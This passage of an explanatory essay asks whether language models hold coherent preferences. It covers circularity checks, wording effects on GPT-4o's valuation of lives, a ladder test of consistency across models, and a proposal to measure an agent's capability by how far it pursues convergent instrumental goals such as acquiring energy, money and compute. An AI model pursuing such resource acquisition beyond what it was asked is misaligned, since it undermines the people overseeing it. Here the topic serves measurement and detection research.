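A Bronars-style check compares the models' answers with random ones. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers for three outcomes are circular, so a model answering at random would produce circles 25% of the time. The largest models had a low rate of circles, so they were clearly not answering at random. But a model that always preferred whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would have no circles either, so a low rate shows only that the answers follow some ranking. Further tests have to show whether that ranking matters to the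 model's behavior. One such test used open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is some evidence that the ranking carries over to answers in another format.

Critics argue that the ranking depends too much on the wording. One critic reran part of the study using the released code. With the original question, GPT-4o seemed to value one atheist's life as much as 5.9 Christians' lives. The critic then changed each option to state who would die as well as who would be saved, and the ratio fell to 1.4. On this view, the original wording sounds like a question about which piece of news the model would rather hear.

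The study's first author replied that this was roughly the intention, and that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their utilities needn't match. He also agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, since letting them reason first brought the ratios closer to 1. Broome's problem is central to this exchange. GPT-4o is inconsistent if the two wordings describe the same outcome, but it may be consistent if they describe different ones. But the more wordings we treat as separate outcomes, the less a fitted utility function helps us predict what the model will do in a new conversation.

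### Better versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote a series of seven versions of each, with each version more desirable than the last in one respect. After checks by people and by another language model, 100 series remained. They then had models choose between every version and the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers the fifth version to the fourth, it should choose the fifth over any other statement at least as often as it chooses the fourth.

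This often failed across 16 model configurations. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared all seven versions with another statement, how often they chose the version rose without a dip as the versions got better in only 59.5% of cases. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. Larger models weren't reliably better, since GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning reached 74.3% and the full GPT-5.4 only 58.6%. Reasoning raised the result for all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered it for GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

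A model that never chose any of the seven versions would pass this measure, because a flat line at zero has no dips. Opus 4.6 seems to have got the highest score partly through flat lines. Its average curve was notably flat, and with reasoning on, only 58% of its cases had a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration. The measure can also be too strict, because one small dip among seven points counts as a failure. In 95.1% of the ladders, a version's place on the ladder did help predict choices the researchers had held back.

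The two studies' results can both be right. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 are mostly far apart in value, so small errors rarely produce a circle. Neighboring versions on a ladder are close together, so errors there are much more likely to show. The models seem to have a rough ranking that is reliable only when outcomes differ a lot in value. Their preferences aren't random, but they fall well short of a maximizer's.

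Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning on, it averaged 89% for statements about life and species and 39% for statements about personal freedom. So a model might resemble a maximizer in one area but not another, which a single figure for the whole model would not show.

### Progress toward goals that suit almost any end

In 2025, the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to measure how capable an agent is without checking whether its choices are consistent. She imagines one system that maximizes the number of paperclips it makes and another that maximizes staples. It would be silly to call the first unintelligent for making few staples. But both would need energy and would become very good at getting it. AI researchers call such aims *convergent instrumental goals* because they are useful for almost any final goal. Taylor suggests, as a rough definition, that an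 agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve these goals across a range of situations.

An observer could easily build a tail test from resource acquisition. The test would rank actions by how much energy, money or computing power they secure, and measure how rarely a reference action secures as much as the policy's action. The observer wouldn't need to know whether the policy is maximizing paperclips or staples.

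A score based on the resources a policy gains is still a chosen score, with the weaknesses of one. A policy that always submits the shortest patch would look ordinary because it doesn't need extra resources. So would a policy that wants to shut down as soon as possible, and Taylor accepts that some goals of this kind count as unintelligent on her definition. A policy might also score highly only because a user asked it to earn a lot of money. The score has little to rank when a policy only answers a single question, because nothing the policy gains can help it later.

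Unlike other scores, resource gain should correlate at least a little with a great many objectives. Testing it counts as a single guess, whereas an observer who tries 1,000 guesses incurs a penalty of about 10 bits for the search. It should work best on policies with ambitious, long-term goals, which are also the policies that worry safety researchers most. A low score is only weak evidence against maximization if the policy's goal is narrow or quickly satisfied.

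Which action seems useful for almost any goal also depends on how finely an observer divides the outcomes. Suppose one action keeps nine outcomes within reach and another leads straight to a tenth. If a policy's favorite outcome is equally likely to be any of the ten, a maximizer takes the first action 90% of the time. But another observer might distinguish 20 versions of the tenth outcome, any of which the policy could pick after taking the second action. If all 29 outcomes are equally likely to be the favorite, a maximizer takes the first action only 31% of the time, so the second looks more useful.

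So the score depends on how finely the observer divides the outcomes, the same problem Broome found with consistency. Taylor sees a similar difficulty. An agent that understood only Newtonian physics might watch another agent build a quantum computer and conclude that it had a strange preference for one arrangement of matter.
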